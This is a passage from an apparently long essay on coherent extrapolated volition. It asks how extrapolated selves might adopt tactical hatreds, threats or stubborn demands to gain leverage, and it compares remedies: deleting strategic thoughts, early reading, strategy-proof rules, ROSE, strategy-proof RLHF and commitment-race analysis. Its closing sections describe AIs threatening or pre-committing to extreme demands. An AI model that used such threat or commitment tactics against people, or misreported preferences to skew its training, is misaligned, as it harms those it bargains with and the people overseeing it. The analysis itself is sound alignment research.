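The process also instructs the AI to delete strategic thoughts in three cases. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check before the first vote, the AI deletes the worry and extrapolates them without it. It does the same before the vote on the fallback. It also removes any thought among the contributors that the fallback, or a fresh start after a shutdown, might be better.

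Arbital explains that the check could otherwise have a "UDT influence" on the extrapolation and on the actual future. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. A self that reasons this way can respond to a veto that nobody has used. For example, the would-be slave owners might foresee the contributors' yes-or-no vote and ask for exactly as much slavery as the contributors would tolerate. The contributors would approve, but their power to veto would already have changed the details of the future.

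The instruction about the contributors keeps them from using the veto as a bargaining tool. Suppose they rate everyone's preferred future at 60, expect the fallback to be worth 80, and consider anything below 0 too horrible to allow. If they vote strategically, they will reject a future that they find quite acceptable, whereas they will approve it if they do not think about the fallback.

All three instructions concern checks, and none covers bargaining among the extrapolated selves, so applying them to bargaining leverage extends the original idea. The extension is natural because in both cases a self learns about a later step in the procedure and changes what it wants in response.

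But deleting every strategic thought would go too far, because it would also prevent honest trades, such as a minority giving way on other issues to protect animals. A designer who wanted to keep such trades could extrapolate people without thoughts of leverage, record their values, and give the record to delegates who know the rule. The delegates could trade votes but not change the values or bind themselves.

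### Three designs

The most direct way to keep out thoughts of leverage is to delete them. The extrapolated self may know the aggregation rule, but whenever it starts to consider which stance would win it the most, the AI removes the thought and carries on as though the self had never had it. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2004 when he discussed Dennis, a man who thinks he ought to own the world, and said he would delete people's own names from their advice before reading it, so that they could recommend only a general policy. Names are easy to find and delete, but Paul's cultivated hatred of Nora need not mention the rule, so the AI would have to catch the thought that led to it.

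Alternatively, the AI could teach the self everything except the rule, record what the self wants, and then apply the rule to that record. Anything the self came to want after learning the rule would not count. The moral parliament is a precedent, because Bostrom kept its delegates ignorant of how votes are really decided. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* concedes that members of a real parliament would eventually work this out, but argues that a designer can stipulate that imaginary delegates stay ignorant. It suggests in a footnote that a similar stipulation could deal with the incentive to misrepresent preferences, which most voting systems create.

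The AI could also ask each self what it would want if it alone decided everything. A sole decider has nobody to bargain with, so it would gain nothing by taking an extreme stance. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, point out that voters have no reason to misstate their first choice if one randomly chosen ballot decides the outcome.

This reasoning covers only the self's first choice. A bargaining rule also depends on how much the self would value getting half of what it wants, and someone who can have everything never has to consider that. The AI would therefore have to ask narrower questions, such as which of two imperfect futures the self would choose if those were the only options. This design would use the answers directly in the aggregation rule, whereas the change-of-rule test uses such answers to detect tactical stances.

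### Knowing everything except the rule

Early reading conflicts with the definition on Arbital, in which people know everything the AI knows. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, points out that the phrase "if we knew more" already makes accuracy part of extrapolation. By that standard, a self with a gap in its knowledge is only partly extrapolated.

A defender of early reading could reply that the knowledge clause is there to correct mistakes about what people are choosing, such as which box holds the diamond. The aggregation rule is not a fact about any of the futures on offer. The clause also leads to a loop if taken literally. The AI will eventually know the result of the bargain, but that result depends on what the selves want, which could depend on their knowing the result. Yudkowsky noticed a related loop in 2004. His AI would look ahead to a future that its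 own output was helping to shape, and he was still looking for an order of evaluation that avoided infinite recursion. One way to break such a loop is to have the selves answer some questions before they know everything.

The selves might even agree to be kept ignorant. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that members of a hiring committee might endorse a chair's decision not to tell them which voting method will be used, if they want less strategic voting and think every possible method is reasonable. The chair would have to choose the method before seeing the votes.

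Deletion lets the self know the rule but prevents it from thinking through the consequences. This conflicts with another part of Arbital's definition, which says that people should be able to consider all the arguments.

The sole-decider question doesn't reliably avoid the problem. A self that knows the real rule can answer the question as a hypothetical, but, as with the change-of-rule test, it could acquire a permanent hatred before the AI asks. To prevent this, the AI would have to let the self develop while falsely believing that it will decide alone. A false belief is a more serious departure from the definition than a missing fact.

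### Selves that work out the rule

A self with most of the AI's knowledge would probably guess what the AI was withholding. It would know that people had proposed extrapolating humanity, it could read their arguments about bargaining rules, and it might recognise its own situation. The AI would have to hide all of this, and perhaps much of economics, to keep the self ignorant. A self that believed it would decide alone might also become suspicious, because it would wonder why an AI built to serve humanity had chosen to obey only one person out of billions.

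Even if the self could not identify the exact rule, it might narrow the possibilities to a few. The remaining uncertainty can sometimes deter it from acting strategically. In an example from Holliday and Pacuit, one of five voters prefers C to B and B to A, and knows how the others will vote. The voter considers lying by ranking B first, A second and C last.

| | Honest ballot elects | Dishonest ballot elects |
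|---|---|---|
| **Instant runoff** (repeatedly eliminates whoever has the fewest first places) | A, the voter's last choice | B, the voter's second choice |
| **Borda count** (two points for a first place, one for a second) | C, the voter's first choice | A, the voter's last choice |

A voter who does not know which method applies cannot safely tell this lie.

Holliday and Pacuit also used a computer to search for cases in which at least one voter would be sure to gain by lying. With three candidates and four voters, they found such cases in 25 per cent of all possible sets of votes under the Borda count, and in 15 per cent under a related method that repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. When voters did not know which of the two methods applied, no lie was sure to help. But with four candidates and four voters, they found a case in which the same lie helps under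 ten of the eleven methods they studied. If voters are willing to tell any lie that might help and cannot hurt, uncertainty can even give them more opportunities to lie. This happens with three candidates and seven voters when they are unsure whether the method is Borda or instant runoff, compared with knowing it is either one.

Whether uncertainty about the AI's rule deters extrapolated selves from adopting extreme stances therefore depends largely on whether the rules they consider possible reward the same stance. Keeping them unsure whether the AI uses the Nash rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would not discourage anyone from adopting a threshold of 0.6, since both rules reward it equally. A self that thought the AI might use a lottery without negotiation would have more reason to hesitate. Under that rule, adopting a new hatred would gain the self nothing, and if it won the lottery,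 it could waste resources on the hatred that would have better served its original values.

With deletion, it does not matter whether the self infers the rule, as long as the AI catches every strategic thought that follows. But many deletions could leave an unrepresentative self. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg examines a related safeguard, in which an extrapolated person can veto the launch of an AI. He argues that there are a great many ways to idealize a person's mind, and that every requirement a designer adds favours some of the resulting minds over others. For example, requiring the mind to approve of the procedure that created it favours minds that cannot see what is wrong with the procedure. Deletion might similarly favour selves that never notice how making threats could benefit them. These selves would need little correction, but they might also fail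 to notice that the rule left them open to other people's threats.

### A believer who refuses half

Suppose Ruth and Omar must agree on how to divide a valley, or a reservoir will flood it. Ruth's religion teaches that three fifths of the valley is holy and that believers must never agree to give up any of the holy land. She would rather let the valley flood than make such an agreement, so she rejects an even split on principle.

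Her extrapolated self then learns that the AI will use the Nash rule, and sees that refusing an even split is also to her advantage. That advantage alone would have made her refuse. It also leads her to prefer a flood to any share below four fifths, although her religion would let her accept three fifths.

Ideally, the AI would remove the extra demand and keep the religious one. The table shows what Ruth would get under the Nash rule if Omar had no threshold of his own.

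| Design | Threshold the AI gives Ruth | Ruth's share |
|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Deleting only the thought that refusing pays** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Deleting every refusal she expects to profit from** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Early reading, after she has formed her religious view** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Early reading, before she has considered sharing holy land** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Sole-decider question** | 0 | 0.5 |

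Deletion works if the AI can separate Ruth's two reasons. She demanded four fifths only because she thought refusing would get her more, so deleting that thought removes the demand and leaves her religious refusal. But one reason may have influenced the other. If the prospect of a larger share led Ruth to read her scriptures more strictly, the strict reading may now convince her on its own. An AI that deleted every profitable refusal as a precaution would remove a conviction she would have held however much she lost by it.

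Strategic thoughts can also make people more moderate. If Ruth had once considered the whole valley holy and softened her view only because she feared losing everything, removing that fear would bring back her original view.

The difficulty with early reading is timing. The AI has to read a believer's values after she has formed the principle but before she has formed the strategy, and the same information may prompt both. If she has never had to share holy land, she may not know whether she could agree to it. To find out, the AI would have to tell her about the valley, Omar and the flood. She would then realise that she was about to negotiate, and might start working out how to win.

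The sole-decider question doesn't reveal her principle, because her religion forbids her to *agree* to give up holy land. If she alone had to choose between half the valley and a flood, she would save half, since there would be no agreement to refuse. The AI would wrongly conclude that she had no objection to an even split. The question would work better if her religion taught that holy land became worthless once outsiders shared it, because she would then choose the flood. It can reveal principles about outcomes but may not reveal principles about how people should deal with one another.

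Even when the AI separates her reasons correctly, Ruth gets four fifths of the valley, which is more than her religion demands.

### Opinions about the procedure itself

CEV is supposed to take account of people's views about fair procedure as well as outcomes. In 2004, Yudkowsky described it as a starting point. The AI would find out what procedure humanity wanted for extrapolating people's wishes, and could replace the original procedure with that one. He rejected starting with an AI that gave each person their own wish, because separate individual volitions could not rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. Extrapolated selves that never think about the aggregation rule could likewise leave its mistakes in place.

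If the AI reads a self's values before the self has heard of the bargaining rule, the self cannot object to that rule. If the AI instead deletes the self's strategic considerations, the self can object, but the AI may mistake the objection for strategy. For example, someone who thinks the Nash rule is unfair because it rewards stubbornness may also stand to gain from a different rule.

A refusal to compromise can come from a considered view about procedure. Yudkowsky wanted to live in a world where people had to compromise when writing ordinary rules, but not when writing the rules for changing those rules. He argued that a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if people must first compromise on how to remove it. An extrapolated self who made this argument could easily look like a hard bargainer.

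A sole decider does not need a fair procedure. Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People need not develop in isolation to be asked the sole-decider question, but they do have to choose as though nobody else had a say. Some would object to having that much power. A committed democrat might answer that everyone should vote on the future, and the AI would then learn nothing about how the democrat would vote.

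A designer could try to recover these opinions by asking for them separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own characteristics or conceptions of a good life. In early reading, by contrast, the self knows its values but not the rule. A designer could combine the two by reading each self's values while it does not know the rule, and asking which rule it prefers while it does not know its values. The self would not know both what it wanted and how to gain an advantage at either point.

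But some opinions about procedure come from the values that the veil hides. Ruth thinks nobody should bargain over the valley's holy land, because she believes it is holy. Behind the veil she would not know she believed this, so she would have less reason to ask for a rule that kept holy land out of the bargain.

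## Changing the aggregation rule so that extreme stances win nothing

A designer would not need to hide the aggregation rule from extrapolated selves if knowing it gave them no reason to change their stances. Most proposals for such a rule were designed to handle sincere fanatics. Tactical stances are harder to handle, because a self that knows the rule can look for whichever stance still gives it an advantage.

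### Strategy-proof rules

Under a strategy-proof rule, no one gains by misreporting their values, whatever others do. Changing a value affects the outcome in the same way as lying about it, so a self would gain nothing by making itself hate something.

Few rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no one can ever gain by lying about their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) notes that a computer can find the best lie by trying every possible ballot. A self with the AI's knowledge would therefore have little trouble finding it.

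Other rules become possible if one of the conditions is relaxed. If only two options can win, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. Limiting what people can want can also make a rule strategy-proof. Suppose five people are deciding what percentage of the future's resources to devote to wild animals. They want 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 per cent, and each likes a result less the further it is from their own figure. If the AI takes the average, the result is 44, and the person who wants 60 can raise it to 52 by demanding 100. If the AI takes the median, the result is 40, and demanding 100 changes nothing. But the median only works if everyone has a preferred point on a single scale, and whole futures differ in far too many ways for that.

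The AI could also choose by lottery. Armstrong suspects that only variants of the random-dictator lottery are strategy-proof, which is close to a theorem Gibbard proved in 1977. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that such results assume people can have a very wide range of preferences, and that narrower assumptions allow more rules.

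A plain lottery among dictators gives a self no reason to adopt an extreme stance, but it is wasteful. In Wei Dai's scheme, two people who each value half the world at 0.8 would get only 0.5 on average from the lottery. Sincere fanatics would also have a real chance of winning. Letting people negotiate avoids the waste, but the procedure is no longer strategy-proof.

The AI could reduce the waste without negotiation by drawing a separate winner for each star. Two people would then each get about half the stars, which each values at 0.8. Nobody could get more stars by becoming more demanding. But if the owners could trade, one could threaten to fill their stars with suffering minds.

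Rules against cruelty might not prevent this. Discussing a proposal for separate utopias, Cederborg imagined an AI serving Bob, who believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. The AI is forbidden to torture anyone or to create a mind that does not consent to exist. So it creates a mind that feels obliged to exist and suffers from its own inner conflicts. It designs this mind so that Steve, a heretic, regards it as a version of himself.

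### Making threats of harm worthless

The simplest change to Parliamentarian CEV would be to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes wins. A group with 1 per cent of the votes would then gain no leverage by threatening to vote for hell. Stubbornness would not help a group either, as long as the others could form a majority without it. For example, if three equal groups are dividing a resource and one insists on 60 per cent, the other two can outvote it and split everything between themselves.

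But under majority voting, a narrow majority could have the AI torture the minority without needing to threaten anyone, so Cederborg did not consider it a good solution. Tactical changes of stance would still help in some cases, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to majority voting among three or more futures.

Wei Dai suggested keeping the lottery but putting a floor under each delegate's utility. No delegate could count any outcome as worse than the status quo, which in this scheme is the lottery itself. If u is what an outcome is worth to a person and s is what the lottery is worth, the delegate would use

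adjusted utility = max(u, s)

In Yudkowsky's example, 1 per cent of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, so the lottery is worth −0.01 to them. With the floor, the majority's delegates count hell as −0.01 too. They would then value the lottery at about 0.99 and concede only about 1 per cent of the future instead of all of it.

Wei Dai expected this to make threats of extremely bad outcomes ineffective, but a worse threat also lowers the floor. If a fraction p of people threaten a hell worth −H, the most that the others would concede falls from p(1 + H) without the floor to p²(1 + H) with it. With p at 1 per cent, they would still concede a tenth of the future to avoid a hell worth −1,000, and all of it to avoid one worth −10,000. Repeatedly recalculating the floor from the adjusted utilities would not help, because the lottery would look better each time, until the delegates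 counted every outcome as equally good. It would be safer to fix the floor in advance, for example at the value of getting nothing.

Any such floor also makes delegates underweight real disasters. Suppose they must choose between a safe successor AI worth 0.5 to everyone and a risky one with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of causing an accident as bad as hell, which is worth −100. The risky AI's true expected value is −39.4, but delegates who count hell as −0.01 would value it at about 0.6 and choose it.

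The floor also does not affect a bare demand for a larger share under the Nash rule. If A has come to regard any share below 0.6 as worse than no deal, the floor only stops A from counting those shares as worse. The Nash rule would not have chosen them anyway, so A still gets 0.8.

### Ignoring hostile preferences

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes to fix this by counting a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or has their approval. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so their delegates would have no reason to vote for the maximum punishment and could not use that vote to bargain for a lesser one.

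This consent rule would also stop ordinary selves from gaining leverage by learning to want hell for everyone else. A designer would have to extend it to cover vows to create hell, since a vow is not a preference. A self could also evade the rule by adopting a preference that upsets people without being about them. For instance, it might come to want a universe full of suffering animals for its own sake, and anyone who cared about animals would concede a lot to prevent that.

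The consent rule does not affect a bare demand for a larger share, because such a demand is about the person making it. This matters little in Parliamentarian CEV, where stubbornness without harm wins nothing, so the rule would remove much of the leverage there. It matters more under the Nash rule, which gives everyone a veto. The AI would ignore any resentment Paul felt about Nora's share of the house, but if he insisted on owning at least three fifths, he would still get four fifths. That demand could also pass a screen for malice.

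The consent rule would also exclude some hostile preferences that seem legitimate, such as a wish to see an unrepentant murderer punished. More generally, Cederborg accepts that an AI with this rule would no longer do what a group wants. He thinks any safe design must give up that aim, because otherwise billions of other people would decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts.

A proposal from a 2021 discussion on LessWrong would set such preferences aside only temporarily. The AI would first adjust each person's utility function as though everyone else's experiences were already exactly as that person would like them to be. Its proposer called this "denosing". If x is the person's own experience, z is everyone else's and y is the rest of the world, then

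denosed utility(x, y) = the highest value of u(x, z, y) for any z

The AI would first find a bargain using these utilities, then use the result as the disagreement point for a second bargain using the original utilities. In the first bargain, Paul's resentment would have no effect, so he and Nora would each get half the house. In the second, neither could end up worse off than that by their own values, so Nora would keep her half. The second bargain would also count kind preferences again, so people could still make deals to help one another. But denosing doesn't change Paul's feelings about his own share, so the bare demand would still win him four fifths.

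### Starting from a world without superintelligence

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) published an agenda that prompted a discussion of another baseline, a world with no superintelligence. A person drawn by lot would choose the outcome, but only from among Pareto improvements on that world, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. A fanatic who won the lottery could not choose to have heretics tortured, because the heretics would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

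Cederborg replied with the example of Gregg and Jeff, who both think it intolerable for an AI to let heretics escape punishment. They define heresy differently, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any outcome that improves someone's life is therefore worse for Gregg or Jeff than having no superintelligence, and any outcome that harms someone is worse for the victim, so no permissible improvement is left. Two such people in a population of billions are enough to cause this, provided that nothing could persuade them to compromise.

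Leaving a few people out of the calculation could be dangerous too. Suppose it covered only Bob, who considers half of humanity heretics, and Dave, an altruist who wants people's lives to go well on average. Both would accept a future that was wonderful for most people and terrible for the heretics. If the world without superintelligence was bad for everyone, Dave might accept extremely bad lives for the heretics as long as people's lives improved on average.

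A tactical self would not want to rule out every improvement. It would do better to rule out only those that gave it less than it could get. Suppose that A and B are dividing one unit, that no superintelligence leaves both with nothing, and that their thresholds are tA and tB. If B wins the draw, B must leave A at least tA. If A wins, A must leave B at least tB. On average,

A's share = ½tA + ½(1 − tB) = (1 + tA − tB) / 2

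This formula is the same as under the Nash rule, so if A adopts a threshold of 0.6 and B stays at 0, A can again expect 0.8. The baseline stops people from threatening to make others worse off than they would be without the AI, but it also gives everyone a veto, so people can gain simply by demanding more. In a population of billions, one self that came to regard any share below half as worse than no AI would get at least half, whoever won the draw.

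The 2021 discussion reached a similar conclusion about a bargain in which everyone dies if talks fail. To stop people from lying, the proposer suggested giving each person an AI lawyer. A critic replied that the lawyers would lie instead by claiming that some outcomes were worse than death, in order to exclude them and leave ones their clients preferred. The lawyers would keep doing this until the risk of leaving no acceptable outcome outweighed the benefit, so there would have to be some chance of everyone dying.

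### Bargaining solutions that depend less on threats

Other solutions keep bargaining but change how the fallback affects the result. Suppose Paul owns a workshop next to Nora's house. Using it himself is worth 4 to him and nothing to her. Lending it to her is worth 1 to him and 9 to her, a total of 10. They can pay each other, so Paul should lend it. The remaining question is how much Nora should pay him.

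The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value is an existing solution for such cases. When only Paul has a choice of actions, it gives him

½ × (largest possible total) + ½ × (his largest possible lead over Nora)

Using the workshop himself would put him 4 ahead, so he gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Suppose that while using it he could also run a machine whose noise would lower Nora's payoff by 20 without benefiting him. His largest lead becomes 24, so he gets (10 + 24)/2 = 17. His payoff rises by half of any harm he can threaten, even though he never runs the machine.

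A series of LessWrong posts looked for a solution without this incentive. One idea was to start from what people would actually do if talks failed. Paul gains nothing from the noise, so he would just use the workshop. He and Nora would then split the gain from lending it, and he would get 7 whether or not he had the machine. But a commenter pointed out that this gives people an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If Paul came to enjoy the noise even slightly, he would run the machine if talks failed, and his payoff would rise to 17.

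The last post in the series proposed random-order surplus extraction, or ROSE. When Paul can act and Nora can only pay, the solution is

Paul's payoff = the most he could get by pleasing himself

Nora's payoff = largest possible total − Paul's payoff

Nora pays just enough to make lending the workshop as good for Paul as his best alternative. He therefore gets 4, and a machine he does not care about makes no difference. When both can act, ROSE averages the results from each of them moving first.

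The table shows Paul's payoff under each solution, rounded to whole numbers.

| | No machine | Machine, but he gains nothing from the noise | He comes to enjoy the noise slightly | He comes to value the noise at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoCo value** | 7 | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| **Realistic fallback** | 7 | 7 | 17 | 21 |
| **ROSE** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Paul lends the workshop in every case, so these are also his payoffs by the values he started with. Under ROSE, a slight taste for cruelty earns him almost nothing, but a strong one still earns him money, because the rule compensates him for giving up something he now really wants. One reader thought such payments reasonable, since someone who would gain 10 from an action should get 10 for not taking it. That seems fair when the desire is genuine, but Paul gets the same payment if he acquired the desire for the money.

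A threshold also still gets a person a larger share under ROSE. When two people divide a resource, the prospect of no deal affects ROSE's choice only by ruling out divisions that either person would like less than no deal. If A has a threshold of 0.6 and B has none, A's possible shares run from 0.6 to 1. ROSE picks the midpoint, 0.8, just as the Nash rule does.

Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so people may have to bargain over which to use. ROSE's inventor conceded that conditional threats still work, though only in proportion to what the threatener stands to gain, not to the harm. The inventor later reported a different solution for two parties that provably avoids this problem, but had not worked out how to extend it to more parties.

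### Strategy-proof learning from human feedback

Researchers now study similar incentives in the training of real AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that these people become strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", as extrapolated selves would.

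*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that closely resembles tactical spite. Two people each care about a different feature of a response. Response *a* is worth ½ to each person, while *b* is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. A method that maximizes total welfare chooses *a*. But if the first person pretends to dislike the feature that the second person likes, the reported total for *a* falls to ½ and the method chooses *b*. An extrapolated self could get the same result by actually acquiring the dislike.

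Strategy-proofness can also greatly reduce welfare. With k people, any strategy-proof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is almost nothing when k is eight billion. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must either follow one person's preferences or choose between a fixed pair of options. Both can be terrible for almost everyone.

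Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the AI can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much each person cares about each feature, takes the median, and allows for errors in the estimates. People can then gain only a little by lying, and less as the AI collects more data. If the AI read people's values exactly, they could gain almost nothing. But the assumption fails when people are dividing a fixed resource, because the AI cannot increase one person's share without reducing someone else's. The method also needs the median to be close to the average, which may not be true if a few people care about something far more than everyone else does.

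Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a person's values are a weighted sum of features, and show that voting separately on each decision is then strategy-proof. The AI counts only which of two responses each person prefers, not how strongly, so someone who came to hate a response a thousand times more would still have just one vote against it. The AI can follow the majority on each decision, or pick a person at random and follow their choice. A single model that varies its responses can reproduce the average results of this lottery.

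Ignoring intensity can hurt minorities. If a policy would make 99 people better off by 1 each and the hundredth worse off by 1,000, a majority vote would adopt it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random-dictator version can lose an unlimited amount of welfare in such cases. It lost only a limited share of welfare on their four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, because minorities with strong preferences facing weakly opposed majorities were not typical of the data. But Arbital's defence of the parliamentary model relies on such a minority, the people who care intensely about animals and trade away other things to protect them, and separate votes would leave these people nothing to trade.

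A designer could protect minorities by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. But the extra weight could reward an extreme stance, because a self could earn it by coming to suffer from whatever the majority wanted. In the chatbot data, a small number of people accounted for most of the sacrifice the guarantee required, and a tactical self would have reason to become one of them.

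*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for less than full strategy-proofness. It proposes a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size and limits what they can gain by lying. Each group does best to report its true favourite, but the proof assumes that groups care only about how often the AI chooses that favourite. So it doesn't cover people who would be fairly happy with a compromise, and they are the ones with something to gain by pretending otherwise. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds that, without payments, groups can usually gain by understating how much they like their less preferred outcomes. Payments are therefore another option, but an extrapolated self could pay only with its share of the future.

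### How the rules compare

| Rule | Stance it blocks | Stance it still rewards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery without negotiation** | All tactical stances | None | Wastes gains from trade, and a sincere fanatic may win |
| **Majority vote** | Threats and stubbornness from groups that others can do without | Some tactical changes of ranking | A narrow majority can do anything to everyone else |
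| **Wei Dai's floor** | Most threats of harm | Threats of extreme harm, unless the floor is fixed, and bare demands where people have a veto | Delegates ignore real disasters |
| **Cederborg's consent rule** | Hatred of particular people | Bare demands where people have a veto, and harmful wants that are not about anyone | Excludes some legitimate grievances |
| **No-superintelligence baseline** | Threats to leave people worse off than without the AI | Bare demands | Two people like Gregg and Jeff can rule out every improvement |
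| **ROSE** | Threats of harm that the threatener does not want to carry out | Strong rewritten desires, bare demands and some conditional threats | May give several answers |
| **Median of each feature** | Nearly all exaggeration | Small lies that exploit errors in the estimates | Cannot divide a fixed resource |
| **Separate vote on each decision** | Exaggeration and threats | None, if values are weighted sums of features | Ignores how strongly minorities feel |

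## Whether threats work between idealized bargainers

An extreme stance in a negotiation gains something only if the other side gives way. If Nora would rather let the house go to auction than give Paul three quarters of it, he would gain nothing from a contract to refuse anything less, and he would not sign it if he knew this. Extrapolated selves would know a great deal about one another, so whether they would make threats depends heavily on whether the others would yield.

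### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. Each would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A bargain has the same structure if each party can either share what is at stake or insist on most of it. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), in which language models play games of this kind.

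| | B shares | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that A and B choose at the same moment. Each does best to share if they expect the other to insist, because sharing then yields 1 and insisting yields 0, and does best to insist if they expect the other to share. The game therefore has three stable outcomes. In two of them, one party insists and the other shares. In the third, each insists with a probability of two thirds, so they clash four times out of nine and get 5/3 each on average, little more than half of what each would get if both shared.

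Now suppose A can visibly commit to insisting before B chooses. B can get 1 by sharing or 0 by insisting, so B shares and A gets 5. Anyone who takes existing commitments as given and makes the best of them is vulnerable to this tactic.

An updateless B instead chooses a policy in advance, knowing that A might foresee it. If B's policy is to always share, A will insist and B will get 1. If B's policy is to share if A shares and insist if A insists, A can get 3 by sharing or 0 by insisting, so A shares and B gets 3. If A insisted anyway, B would get 0 by insisting and 1 by sharing. An updateless B would still insist, because A would normally insist only if it expected B to share.

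This reasoning assumes that A responds to B's policy. Let q be the probability that A will insist whatever B's policy is. Yielding is worth 1 to B, and refusing is worth

3(1 − q)

so B should refuse as long as q is below two thirds. But if a clash meant a hell worth −100 instead of 0, refusing would be worth 3(1 − q) − 100q, which is more than 1 only if q is below about 2 per cent. The worse the threatened outcome, the surer B has to be that A would never threaten someone who refuses.

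### Why refusal might be enough

If A knew that B would refuse, A would have no reason to make the threat. Parfit's people who ignore all threats protect themselves in this way. Even a chance of refusal can deter threats. The altruists who threatened hell for the sake of wild animals would have done better to make no threat if the chance that the others would refuse was more than about a third.

Yudkowsky has described a policy of partial refusal. Suppose that he and someone else are dividing $10 and he thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person will leave them both with nothing unless they get $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average and would gain nothing by asking for more. In general, he would agree with a probability just below

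fair share / share demanded

so someone who demanded four fifths would get a deal slightly less than five times in eight. If the other person sincerely believes that $6 is fair, this policy costs both of them less than outright refusal, because they still usually reach a deal.

Extrapolated selves could probably make policies of refusing threats credible, since an AI that reads minds would show who really meant to refuse. But these selves start out as people, and Wei Dai doubts that people are good at resisting threats. He pointed out that governments quite often negotiate with terrorists and that many heroes in popular films give in. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. Extrapolated selves would have no government to suppress threats among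 them, so the aggregation rule would have to do it.

### Threateners who ignore refusal

A can be updateless too. If A expects B to adapt to other people's policies, A does best to insist regardless of B's policy, and B's refusal then doesn't deter A. The reasoning that leads B to refuse can also lead A to insist, and if both act on it, they both get nothing.

A commenter on the LessWrong posts that led to the ROSE solution raised the same difficulty. The realistic fallback ignores threats that nobody would want to carry out once talks had failed, but updateless agents choose whichever policy gets them the most overall, not what would be best after talks fail. In chicken, that policy may well be to drive straight on. The commenter added that if the parties always reached agreement, nobody would find out what happens when talks break down, so talks would have to fail occasionally.

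A threatener could also turn Yudkowsky's policy against him. The policy gives people a reason not to demand more than Yudkowsky thinks fair. Another commenter in the discussion where he proposed it imagined someone who punishes people more the further their idea of a fair share is from the punisher's, which gives them a reason to adopt the punisher's idea. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent agents to settle on policies that reward nobody for such manoeuvres. The commenter asked why the agents' policies would all be compatible, since the best policy for each agent depends on what it believed about the others at the outset.

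Extrapolated selves might agree more than separately built AIs would, because they would all end up with the same AI's knowledge. But if each chose its policy early in its extrapolation, it would rely on the beliefs of one particular person, who might expect everyone else to give in.

### Who commits first

According to Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*, agents who care only about the expected consequences of their actions are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats. When two of them play chicken, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins. Each therefore has a reason to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

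An agent commits "first" here if it settles its own policy before learning about the other's. If A commits without working out what B will do, and B works out A's commitment before choosing, A has the advantage even if B chooses earlier in time.

Extrapolation could therefore put a self at a disadvantage. A self that learned everything the AI knew before choosing a policy would know about every commitment that others had already made. If it responded to them, it could get a smaller share than a less thoughtful self that made a commitment in the first moments of its extrapolation. Yudkowsky is suspicious of any theory of rational bargaining in which the agent with less computing power wins, and an updateless self would not give way merely because it had learned more. But it would still need to have chosen a sensible policy, which requires knowledge.

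One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in a game of chicken could wear a blindfold, because an opponent gains nothing by throwing out a steering wheel if the driver can't see it. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, similarly argued that a superintelligence could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought a version of the proposal might keep slightly incompatible commitments from ending in disaster.

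A self that knows everything the AI knows cannot stay ignorant of the other selves' policies, but a designer could make every self fix its policy before any of them learns about the others'. No self could then gain by committing first, but they could still make incompatible demands because none of them could foresee a clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if their demands clashed, but an AI known to back down would invite high demands.

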